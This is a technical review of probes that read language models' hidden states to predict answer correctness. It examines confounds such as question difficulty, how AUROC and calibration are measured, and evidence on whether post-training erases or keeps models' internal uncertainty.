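# Confounds and generalization failures of hidden-state correctness probes

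## What a correctness probe is and what it is used to argue

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. Researchers train it on questions the model has already answered, normally without changing the model itself. Such probes often predict errors better than the confidence the model states in words. Most language models in public use have gone through post-training, which covers all training after the initial pretraining on text, including instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and tends to make models overconfident. Several researchers argue from the probes' success that if a probe can still extract reliable probabilities from an overconfident model, the model has kept its calibrated uncertainty and merely fails to express it. This report calls that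 claim retained calibration. It may not follow, because a probe can predict correctness for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge.

Two papers began this line of work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to output P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from an extra output attached at the last token of the question. They fine-tuned the whole model, so P(IK) was not yet a probe of an unchanged model. It was well calibrated on held-out trivia but often poorly calibrated elsewhere, and they noted that it might instead track only how hard a question is. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did not change the model. They trained a small neural network on the model's activations as it read true and false sentences. On topics absent from the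 training data, the network labelled 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the model, and they interpreted this as access to the model's internal belief. Most of their sentences came from tables of facts, so the result concerned the truth of a sentence more than the correctness of a model's own answer.

### Hidden states and the fitting of a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state. Llama 2 7B, one of the two models Azaria and Mitchell studied, has 32 layers, so a 20-token question produces 640 hidden states, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually pick one of them, often from a middle or later layer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes work best in those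 layers.

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on some hundreds or thousands of questions, stores the chosen hidden state $h_i$ for each question $i$, and grades each answer, with $y_i = 1$ for right and $y_i = 0$ for wrong. The usual probe is a logistic regression, whose form *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) writes in the standard way:

$$\hat p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

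Here $w$ holds one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. The vector $w$ is the probe direction: the probe measures how far a hidden state lies along it and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to a wrong answer or a low one to a right answer. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because hidden states have so many coordinates. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, worked with vectors of 24,576 numbers and at first only 170 questions per task, and compressed the vectors before fitting. A probe with that many weights can match its training data by chance, so it should be judged only by its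 score on held-out questions. Even that score can be inflated if the training set contains near-copies of test items. This happened in Kirin's earlier work on the same model, which built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random.

If the penalty excludes $b$, as it normally does, setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\sum_i \hat p_i = \sum_i y_i$. The probe's average probability over its training questions therefore equals the base rate, the share of those questions that the model answers correctly. This matters for the later discussion of calibration because the average depends only on the labels and would be the same even if the hidden states were random noise.

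Some probes take a different form. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use the difference between the average hidden states of correctly and incorrectly answered questions as the direction. The resulting score is a position along that direction, not a probability.

### Where the probe reads and who grades the answers

A question-only probe reads the hidden state after the question and before any answer token, while an answer-side probe reads hidden states during or after the answer. Orgad and colleagues compared the two on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 and a probe at the token holding the answer reached 0.85. On mathematics, the scores were 0.72 and 0.92.

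Some gap like this is expected, because a model that samples its answers can get the same question right once and wrong the next time, while a question-only probe has to give both attempts the same score. An answer-side probe can use the answer itself, so it may be checking a finished answer when the researcher believes it is predicting whether the model will get it right. In a logic task, Kirin stopped the probe just before the model's final-answer line, and later found that 871 of 1,557 gradable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

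The grading method determines what a correctness probe learns, because the grades are its training labels. For short factual answers, researchers usually match the text against a list of accepted answers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) runs the model's code against unit tests. Orgad and colleagues mostly used automatic rules, with a language model as grader in one case, and left out questions that the model refused to answer. Some studies grade one answer per question, while Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30, so a question with 20 right answers entered the training set 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. The training target is then the model's success rate on that question.

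Each of these methods can go wrong in a way that a probe can exploit. Answer keys are often incomplete. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, for which the key accepts only physics. A model that gives another correct answer is marked wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have bad keys. On a set of school mathematics problems, Kirin found that 60.6% of answers counted as correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the gradable answers were correct. Many of the original errors were answers cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on them would partly predict length. A right answer can also be luck. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a random pick is right about three times in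 four, an example the P(IK) paper credits to Owain Evans.

### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

Two measures dominate the literature, and they answer different questions. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

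Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the correct and the wrong answer. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that halves all its probabilities keeps the same AUROC.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A predictor is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives probability 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, typically ten, and averages the gap between stated probability and observed accuracy:

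$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average stated probability within the bin. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports large gaps between confidence and accuracy in a forecasting model. Its predictions came true 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its hidden states.

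A low ECE does not show that a predictor can tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a predictor can push ECE towards zero by giving every question the dataset's overall accuracy. If a model gets 55% of questions right, a predictor that always outputs 0.55 is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on trivia kept its ranking ability on a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. A claim that hidden states hold calibrated uncertainty therefore needs evidence of both ranking ability and calibration, because a high AUROC shows only the first.

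### What post-training does to expressed confidence

The claim of retained calibration assumes that instruction tuning makes models' calibration worse, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions, each in its base version (pretraining only) and its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. The chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, added another 0.027. The combined effect of tuning and template varied widely, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

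*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend on free-form factual questions in five pairs of base and post-trained models. Wrong answers that the model assigned a probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Accuracy fell in all five pairs, by about ten points in this one, so the rise reflects both more errors and higher confidence. Removing the chat format from three of the post-trained models reduced the confident errors, but they were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

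The effect on calibration depends on the kind of post-training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made Qwen3-8B more accurate but also more confident when wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration damaged by reinforcement learning. The evidence supports little more than the claim that post-training tends to worsen calibration, and these 2026 measurements all come from open models of at most 70 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they note that OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 documented how training on human feedback affects calibration.

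Tuning can damage a model's calibration or its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and the case for looking inside the model is strongest when the outputs have lost both. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model tuned on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that flattening its output probabilities with a single temperature setting largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. If one rescaling restores calibration, the outputs still held the useful information, and no probe is needed to explain where it went. Huang and colleagues found a more serious loss using semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and scores how much their meanings disagree. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned models, which is about chance level, and rescaling cannot fix that.

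### The argument for retained calibration

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that overconfidence in stated probabilities is "a failure to read out signals that are already present" in the hidden states. Their probe uses ridge regression, a penalised linear fit, to predict the model's success rate over 50 sampled answers from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with binned accuracy, and the best fit explained 55% of the variance in success rate on test questions.

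Step 1: A probe on the hidden states predicts, for questions outside its training set, whether the model's answers are right.

Step 2: So the hidden states carry information about correctness.

Step 3: So that information concerns the model's own knowledge.

Step 4: So the model has calibrated uncertainty, which its outputs fail to express.

If the data splits and labels are sound, held-out AUROC or explained variance supports the claim that the probe predicts correctness. It then follows almost by definition that the hidden states carry information about correctness, since data statistically unrelated to an outcome can't predict it above chance. This second claim is weak because, for a fixed model, the hidden state at the end of a question is a function of the text up to that point, and an outsider can use the same text to guess fairly well whether the model will succeed. In the code study,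 prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe.

Most of the dispute is about whether these probes detect the model's own knowledge. Seo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in a hidden state. Question-side information is what any reader could tell from the question, such as its topic, format and general difficulty. Model-side information is specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. Both predict correctness. A model that is strong in science and weak in history will fail more history questions, so a probe that only detects history questions will predict many of those failures. Detecting the format also helps, because blind guessing gets about 50% of yes-or-no questions right but almost no open questions. Kirin compares this to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and is often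 right without having watched the student.

AUROC on a mixed set of questions cannot show which kind of information a probe has found. Comparative tests can, by checking whether a predictor that sees only the question text does as well, whether a different model's hidden states do as well, whether the probe can separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and whether it still works on a dataset where the link between topic and success no longer holds. To find the direction that controls stated confidence, Miao and Ungar compared high and low statements of confidence about the same question, which they note removes difficulty and topic as confounds. Their accuracy probe compares different questions, so difficulty and topic can still confound it.

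The conclusion that the model has calibrated uncertainty needs still more evidence. The scale of a probe's probabilities comes at least partly from the labels, as the property of $b$ shows, so good calibration on questions like the training questions is weak evidence about the model. Calibration on a set with a different base rate would be stronger evidence. "Has" also suggests that the model represents the quantity or uses it. A probe's predictions cannot establish either, so this requires experiments that alter the hidden state and observe what changes in the output. The word "retained" is justified only by the same measurement before and after post-training, but the correlation of 0.80 comes from a model that had not been post-trained.

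### A probe that reads only the difficulty

A small calculation shows how well a probe could predict correctness from information about the question alone. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, getting 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (500) | 450 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Hard (500) | 100 | 400 | 0.2 |
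| Total | 550 | 450 | |

The probe detects which group a question belongs to and nothing else. It outputs 0.9 for every easy question and 0.2 for every hard one. Its calibration is perfect: among the questions at 0.9 exactly 90% are right, among those at 0.2 exactly 20% are, and so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.9 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.2 - 0.2| = 0$$

For AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 550 × 450 = 247,500 pairs. The right answer scores higher when it is easy and the wrong one is hard, in 450 × 400 = 180,000 pairs. The two tie when both come from the same group, in 450 × 50 + 100 × 400 = 62,500 pairs. In the remaining 5,000 pairs the wrong answer scores higher. Counting ties as half,

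$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{180{,}000 + 31{,}250}{247{,}500} \approx 0.85$$

That equals the score of the best answer-side probe on trivia in the Mistral comparison above, and no published probe matches this one's ECE. Yet the probe gives all 500 easy questions one score and all 500 hard questions another, so its AUROC within each group is 0.5. It cannot distinguish the 100 hard questions that the model gets right from the other hard questions. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, does not reveal this failure either, since it is 0.125 for this probe and 0.2475 for a predictor that always outputs 0.55.

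The hidden state contributed only the distinction between easy and hard questions, which a person could draw from the question. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 are success rates that came from the training labels. The result looks like self-knowledge because these rates are accurate for this particular model, but fitting the same distinction to a weaker model's labels would yield lower probabilities that were just as well calibrated.

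The AUROC depends heavily on the mix of questions. If the overall accuracy stays at 55% but the model gets 60% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, the same probe, refitted to output 0.6 and 0.5, still has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC drops to 0.55. A benchmark on which success rates vary sharply between recognisable groups of questions will therefore inflate the AUROC of any probe that can recognise the groups. ParaRel, a set of factual questions sorted by domain, is one such benchmark. When Seo and colleagues graded Llama 3 8B on it, the success rates within domains lay mostly towards 0 or 1 rather than around one half.

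## Probes compared before and after post-training

Testing whether calibration persists after post-training requires taking the same measurement on a base model and on a post-trained model built from it. The studies that come closest to this disagree, and the most direct result on each side is weaker than it looks.

### Refitted and frozen probes

After post-training, researchers can either refit a probe or freeze it. To refit it, they train a new probe on the post-trained model's hidden states, with labels from that model's own answers. To freeze it, they apply the base model probe's weights $w$ and $b$ unchanged to the post-trained model's hidden states. This is possible because post-training normally leaves the architecture alone, so both models produce vectors of the same length at the same layer.

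If a probe refitted on the post-trained model works, that model's hidden states carry information about which of its answers are right. Post-training could have created this information, so it need not have come from the base model. A frozen probe tests only whether the direction learned on the base model still separates right answers from wrong ones. If it fails, the information may still be present along a different direction, which only refitting can detect.

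Neither test shows whether a probe relies on information about the model or about the question. Because both models receive the same questions, a probe that detects only the topic will pass both tests if the two models are strong and weak in the same subjects.

### Miao and Ungar's results come from a base model

The accuracy-probe results described earlier come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They are easy to mistake for findings about post-trained models because Miao and Ungar studied both base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families.

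Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to the same base model to predict the confidence the model states when asked to rate a question without answering it. This probe explained 85% of the variance. The two probe directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model likely keeps its chance of being correct and its stated confidence in separate parts of the hidden state.

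The small cosine is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two random vectors of 3,584 numbers, the width of this model, have a cosine of about 0.017 in typical size. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, where random sets gave 79. So the fitted directions do seem unrelated. The scores along them can still be correlated, because the correlation depends on how the hidden states vary:

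$$\text{corr}(w_1^\top h,\, w_2^\top h) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Perpendicular directions give uncorrelated scores only for special forms of $\Sigma$, such as equal variance in every direction. Any gap between the accuracy probe and stated confidence already exists in a model without post-training, so post-training cannot be its cause.

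Their test on instruction-tuned models covers only stated confidence. They gave each base model the same question with 11 different instructions that encouraged more or less confidence. They then subtracted the average hidden state for stated confidence below 25% from the average for stated confidence above 75%. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states during generation, known as steering, raises or lowers the model's stated confidence. Vectors from the base models also changed stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated 88.4% confidence on average without steering, 38.6% with strong negative steering and 98.6% with strong positive steering. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence ranged from 11.4% to 95.8%.

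Miao and Ungar infer that the confidence direction partly survives post-training, and their result supports this. They also suggest that these models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal, not because they have lost it. The result doesn't show this, because their vector lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which it could do even in a model that had lost all information about its own accuracy. Supporting the second inference would require an accuracy probe on the instruction-tuned models.

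A final experiment used the accuracy probe to choose a separate steering strength for each question. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's outputs had first been corrected using a curve fitted to graded answers. The low ECE therefore shows that steering can make a model state the numbers supplied by a calibrated outside predictor.

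### Mapping hidden states back to the base model

Better evidence for retention comes from Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, who worked on post-trained models directly. They start from the observation that base models assign better calibrated probabilities to answers on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. One of their methods gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and takes the average probability that the base model assigns to its tokens. The other method dispenses with running the base model. It maps each final-layer hidden state $h^{\text{post}}$ of the post-trained model to an estimate of what the base model would have computed on the same text, and passes that estimate through the base model's output layer $U$:

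$$\tilde h_t = W h^{\text{post}}_t + c, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(U \tilde h_{t-1})[y_t]$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $T$ is the answer's length. The matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ are fitted to minimise the squared distance between the estimate and the base model's actual hidden state, without using any graded answers.

The table shows TriviaQA results, with ECE first and the Brier score second. Lower is better for both. Temperature scaling rescales the post-trained model's output probabilities using a single number fitted to graded answers.

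| Post-trained model | Own probabilities | Mapped to base | Scored by base | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.039 / 0.185 | 0.031 / 0.172 | 0.023 / 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.139 / 0.192 | 0.112 / 0.179 | 0.090 / 0.185 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 / 0.247 | 0.031 / 0.197 | 0.027 / 0.195 | 0.029 / 0.194 |

The mapping helped after every stage of OLMo 2's post-training and in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information "is not entirely lost during post-training".

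The mapping never used grades, so its low ECE cannot come from fitting the base rate, which is an advantage over a correctness probe. But for Llama 3.1 8B the matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million weights, all trained to imitate the base model, and the base model's output layer then produces the probabilities. The experiment shows that the base model's confidence in an answer can be roughly reconstructed from the post-trained hidden states. It is less clear that the post-trained model still has this uncertainty. A useful control would train the same mapping from the hidden states of an unrelated model. If that recovered the base model's confidence equally well, the original result would not be evidence that the uncertainty survived post-training.

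Another doubt comes from temperature scaling, which gave a lower Brier score than the mapping in all three models on TriviaQA and the three other open-answer datasets. On these questions, the models' outputs still held at least as much useful information as the mapping provided, but on the wrong scale. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, the mapping did better, with a Brier score of 0.150 in Llama 3.1 8B compared with 0.202 for temperature scaling. There the mapping recovered something that no single rescaling could. Its ECE also barely changed on average when it was applied to a different dataset, while the ECE of temperature scaling rose by an average of 0.089 in the tests on Llama.

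Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, also finds some signal left in the outputs. In one training pipeline, average next-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens, fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after preference tuning. The final value is 66% of the base model's, but entropy's relation to correctness may not have weakened by the same proportion. On questions where ten sampled answers all had the same meaning, token entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.603.

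### A reported loss of uncertainty in reasoning models

The main evidence against retained calibration concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, refitted a question-only probe in five pairs of models and tested it on a random 20% of TriviaQA questions. Probe accuracy fell when the reasoning training was only reinforcement learning (RL) or only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and rose when it was SFT followed by RL. They concluded that the models with only one kind of training had lost information about their uncertainty.

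The paper also reports how many TriviaQA questions each model answers correctly. The table lists these figures beside the probe results, with the original model first and the reasoning model second in each cell.

| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy (%) | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
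| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

Nine of the ten probe accuracies equal the model's TriviaQA accuracy to the decimal, which is what a probe would score by predicting "correct" for every question. Such a probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The exception is the probe on the base version of MiMo-7B, which scored 53.9%, below the 54.6% it would have scored by predicting "wrong" every time.

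The low values are odd because always guessing the more common of two classes scores at least 50%. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero gets 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that labeled every answer incorrect would score 84.5%, but the table reports 15.5%. A logistic regression with a free constant $b$ would normally learn to do at least as well as that constant guess.

The exact matches are hard to explain even with constant probes. Yao and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on 17,944 questions. If they drew the probe's test questions from the same set, the base rate in a random fifth would typically differ from the full set's by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, and nine exact matches would be very unlikely. The tables don't show why the figures agree. As they stand, the probe results match the changes in TriviaQA accuracy and provide no separate evidence that uncertainty was lost, or that it improved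 in the models with both kinds of training. The Qwen3-32B row compares the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, rather than before and after training.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration without the probe. They sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. On this measure, ECE rose by 0.042 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, and fell by 0.026 to 0.12 in GLM-Z1-32B. These changes in the outputs could occur whether the hidden states had lost the information or kept it.

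Other refitted probes do work on reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports AUROC above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1 on questions like those in the training data, mostly mathematics and logic. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe applied just before the answer was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence on factual questions, in two families of reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. It did not detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently, which are the errors that most need detecting. These results count against the general claim that reasoning training erases decodable information about correctness, but they don't show how much of it the base models had.

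### How changed answers distort the comparison

Even two properly fitted probes would be difficult to compare, because post-training changes the model's answers, and the labels come from grading those answers. When accuracy drops from 54.5% to 34.4%, as in DeepMath-Zero, the label changes for at least 20.1% of the questions, and for more if some answers went from wrong to right. The probes on the base model and the post-trained model are then predicting different sets of labels.

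Post-training can also change the kind of errors a model makes. Yao and colleagues found that in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, the model repeated the same flawed line of reasoning, sometimes until it ran out of space. They did not find this in the model it was trained from. A question-only probe on DeepMath-Zero therefore has to predict whether the model will get stuck as well as whether it knows the fact.

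Accuracy is an especially poor measure here because it depends on the base rate even when the probe has no information. Let $\pi$ be the base rate of correct answers. A probe that always predicts "correct" scores $\pi$, and a probe that always predicts the more common class scores $\max(\pi, 1-\pi)$. As $\pi$ falls from 0.545 to 0.344, the first probe's accuracy drops by 20.1 percentage points and the second's rises by 11.1. A paper could report these changes as a large loss and a large gain, even though neither probe distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

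Both of these probes have an AUROC of 0.5, so using AUROC removes this artefact. But AUROC still depends on which questions the model gets right. In the earlier example of a probe that reads only difficulty, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.55 when the success rates on easy and hard questions moved closer together. Post-training that mainly improves accuracy on hard questions could cause the same fall without removing any information from the hidden states.

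Calibration is even more sensitive to changed labels when the probe is frozen. Suppose the hidden states did not change, so the probe's average output stayed at the old base rate of 0.545 while accuracy fell to 0.344. ECE is always at least the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so it would be at least 0.201 however well the probe ranked the answers. Correcting for the new base rate could remove much of that error, and the error would not show that the hidden states had lost information about uncertainty.

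RL may change the correctness labels much more than the hidden states. Yao and colleagues found that the average weight change from training was about 80 times smaller in DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with RL, than in a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. However, a small change in weights can have large effects.

One remedy is to score both probes only on questions that both models answer correctly or both answer incorrectly. This makes the labels identical but discards every question on which post-training changed whether the answer was correct. Another remedy is to have both models read the same text and predict a property of it, so that the labels do not depend on either model.

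### Frozen probes with fixed labels

Several studies compare base and post-trained models in this second way. They show how much a probe direction tends to move, but they are evidence about retained calibration only by analogy, because none of their probes predicts whether the model's own answer is right.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on five datasets to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on a sixth. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged classified 81% to 99% of statements correctly, depending on the dataset. Probes refitted on the instruction-tuned model scored within four percentage points of the base model's probe on every dataset. The results on Mistral 7B were similar.

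The frozen probe correctly classified 81.1% of statements about cities on the base model it was trained on and 95.9% on the instruction-tuned model. Post-training may have separated true from false statements more clearly or shifted the hidden states relative to the probe's fixed cutoff of zero, and accuracy alone does not show which.

Post-training does not preserve every direction as well as the truth direction. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse in only 8% of cases. Post-training may therefore change a correctness direction even when it preserves a truth direction.

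Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model derived from each. The direction between the average safe and the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

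Some simple geometry explains why a probe can tolerate this much rotation. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, with means $d'$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. The second formula assumes that post-training changes nothing else about the scores. For a correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.75, a rotation of 35 degrees would lower it only to 0.71. In the distilled models, Tsatsos found that the frozen probes kept even more of the separation between the classes than $\cos\theta$ predicts. So a rotated direction is poor evidence that a probe has stopped working, and a frozen probe that still works is poor evidence that the hidden states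 have stayed the same.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines whether post-training changes a model's hidden states or only how the model turns them into answers. Laubrock used the same prompt to ask six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the collection. The models' own answers did much worse, and post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average. Simple word counts did as well as the probes or better, so the hidden states held no more information about authorship than the text itself.

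Three of the base models had public checkpoints from each training stage. For two of these, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, Laubrock swapped hidden states between the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers on, swapping the hidden states at positions after the text carried over the change in the answers, but swapping those of the text itself did not. The last token of a chat prompt comes after the question, so a correctness probe there may pick up changes in how the model prepares its answer that a probe on the question would miss.

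Laubrock also found a case where post-training helped. Several base models answered poorly when asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, although probes on their hidden states were almost perfect. After post-training, the models answered well. Base models can therefore also have a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers, and post-training can close it.

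To test what determines the direction of the change, Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 judgments of who wrote a text. Correctly labelled judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where different cues mark AI writing. The probes on the texts themselves hardly changed. If calibration is retained, correctness should show the same pattern, with the model's answers shifting while the information in its hidden states remains.

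## Baselines that see only the question text

Laubrock's check of probes against simple word counts also works for correctness. A researcher trains one classifier on the hidden states and another on the words of the questions, gives both the same labels from the model's graded answers, and counts only the difference:

$$\text{margin} = \text{performance of the probe} - \text{performance of the text classifier}$$

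The text classifier, trained on this model's successes and failures, can learn that the model does badly on history, but it can't detect whether the model retrieved a particular date because it has no access to the model's activations.

A probe's margin over a text-only baseline depends on the strength of the text classifier. A powerful enough classifier could in principle compute a question-only probe's input from the question, so a margin does not show that the hidden states contain something absent from the text. If the classifier is too weak to recognise topics, the margin includes the probe's ability to recognise them. A classifier strong enough to imitate the model leaves no margin, even when the model's hidden states encode whether it can answer. A useful baseline recognises topic, format and general difficulty but stores few facts. Researchers have used prompt length, word frequencies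 and small sentence encoders. Other language models make stronger baselines but raise separate problems.

### Shortcuts in the question sets

Seo and colleagues looked for features of common question sets that predict a model's success without any information about the model. Incomplete answer keys are one source of such features. The ParaRel question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work has this fault, as does a SimpleQuestions question asking for a TV action show, for which only one title is accepted. Mintaka, a set of trivia questions written by crowd workers, mostly avoids the problem by adding details that leave only one possible answer.

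A probe that relies on a question's domain goes wrong on exceptions, such as when a model that is weak in history answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly. Accuracy also varies with question type. On Mintaka, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions, 55% of those asking for a person, place or thing, and 40% of those asking for a number.

Some datasets also include questions whose answers change, such as Barack Obama's age, or questions of opinion, where the label depends on the grader's convention. Seo and colleagues expect that there are more shortcuts no one has found yet, so removing the known ones cannot show that a dataset has no shortcuts.

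### The Approximate Question-side Effect

They instead estimate the combined effect of all such shortcuts, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They pass each question through Sentence-BERT, a network with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. They then train a classifier, a small three-layer network, to predict from that vector whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. This classifier's score is the AQE. A second classifier with the same design takes Llama's hidden state before it answers as input.

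The method assumes that the encoder captures the same general features of a question as Llama does, and that it stores so few facts that its knowledge is unrelated to Llama's. If both assumptions hold, the encoder's score measures question-side information. Seo and colleagues attribute the rest of the probe's score to model-side information.

Across six datasets, the encoder's AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 0.826. It was highest on ParaRel, where the probe reached 0.888, so a very small model with no access to Llama's internal activity came within 0.062 of the probe.

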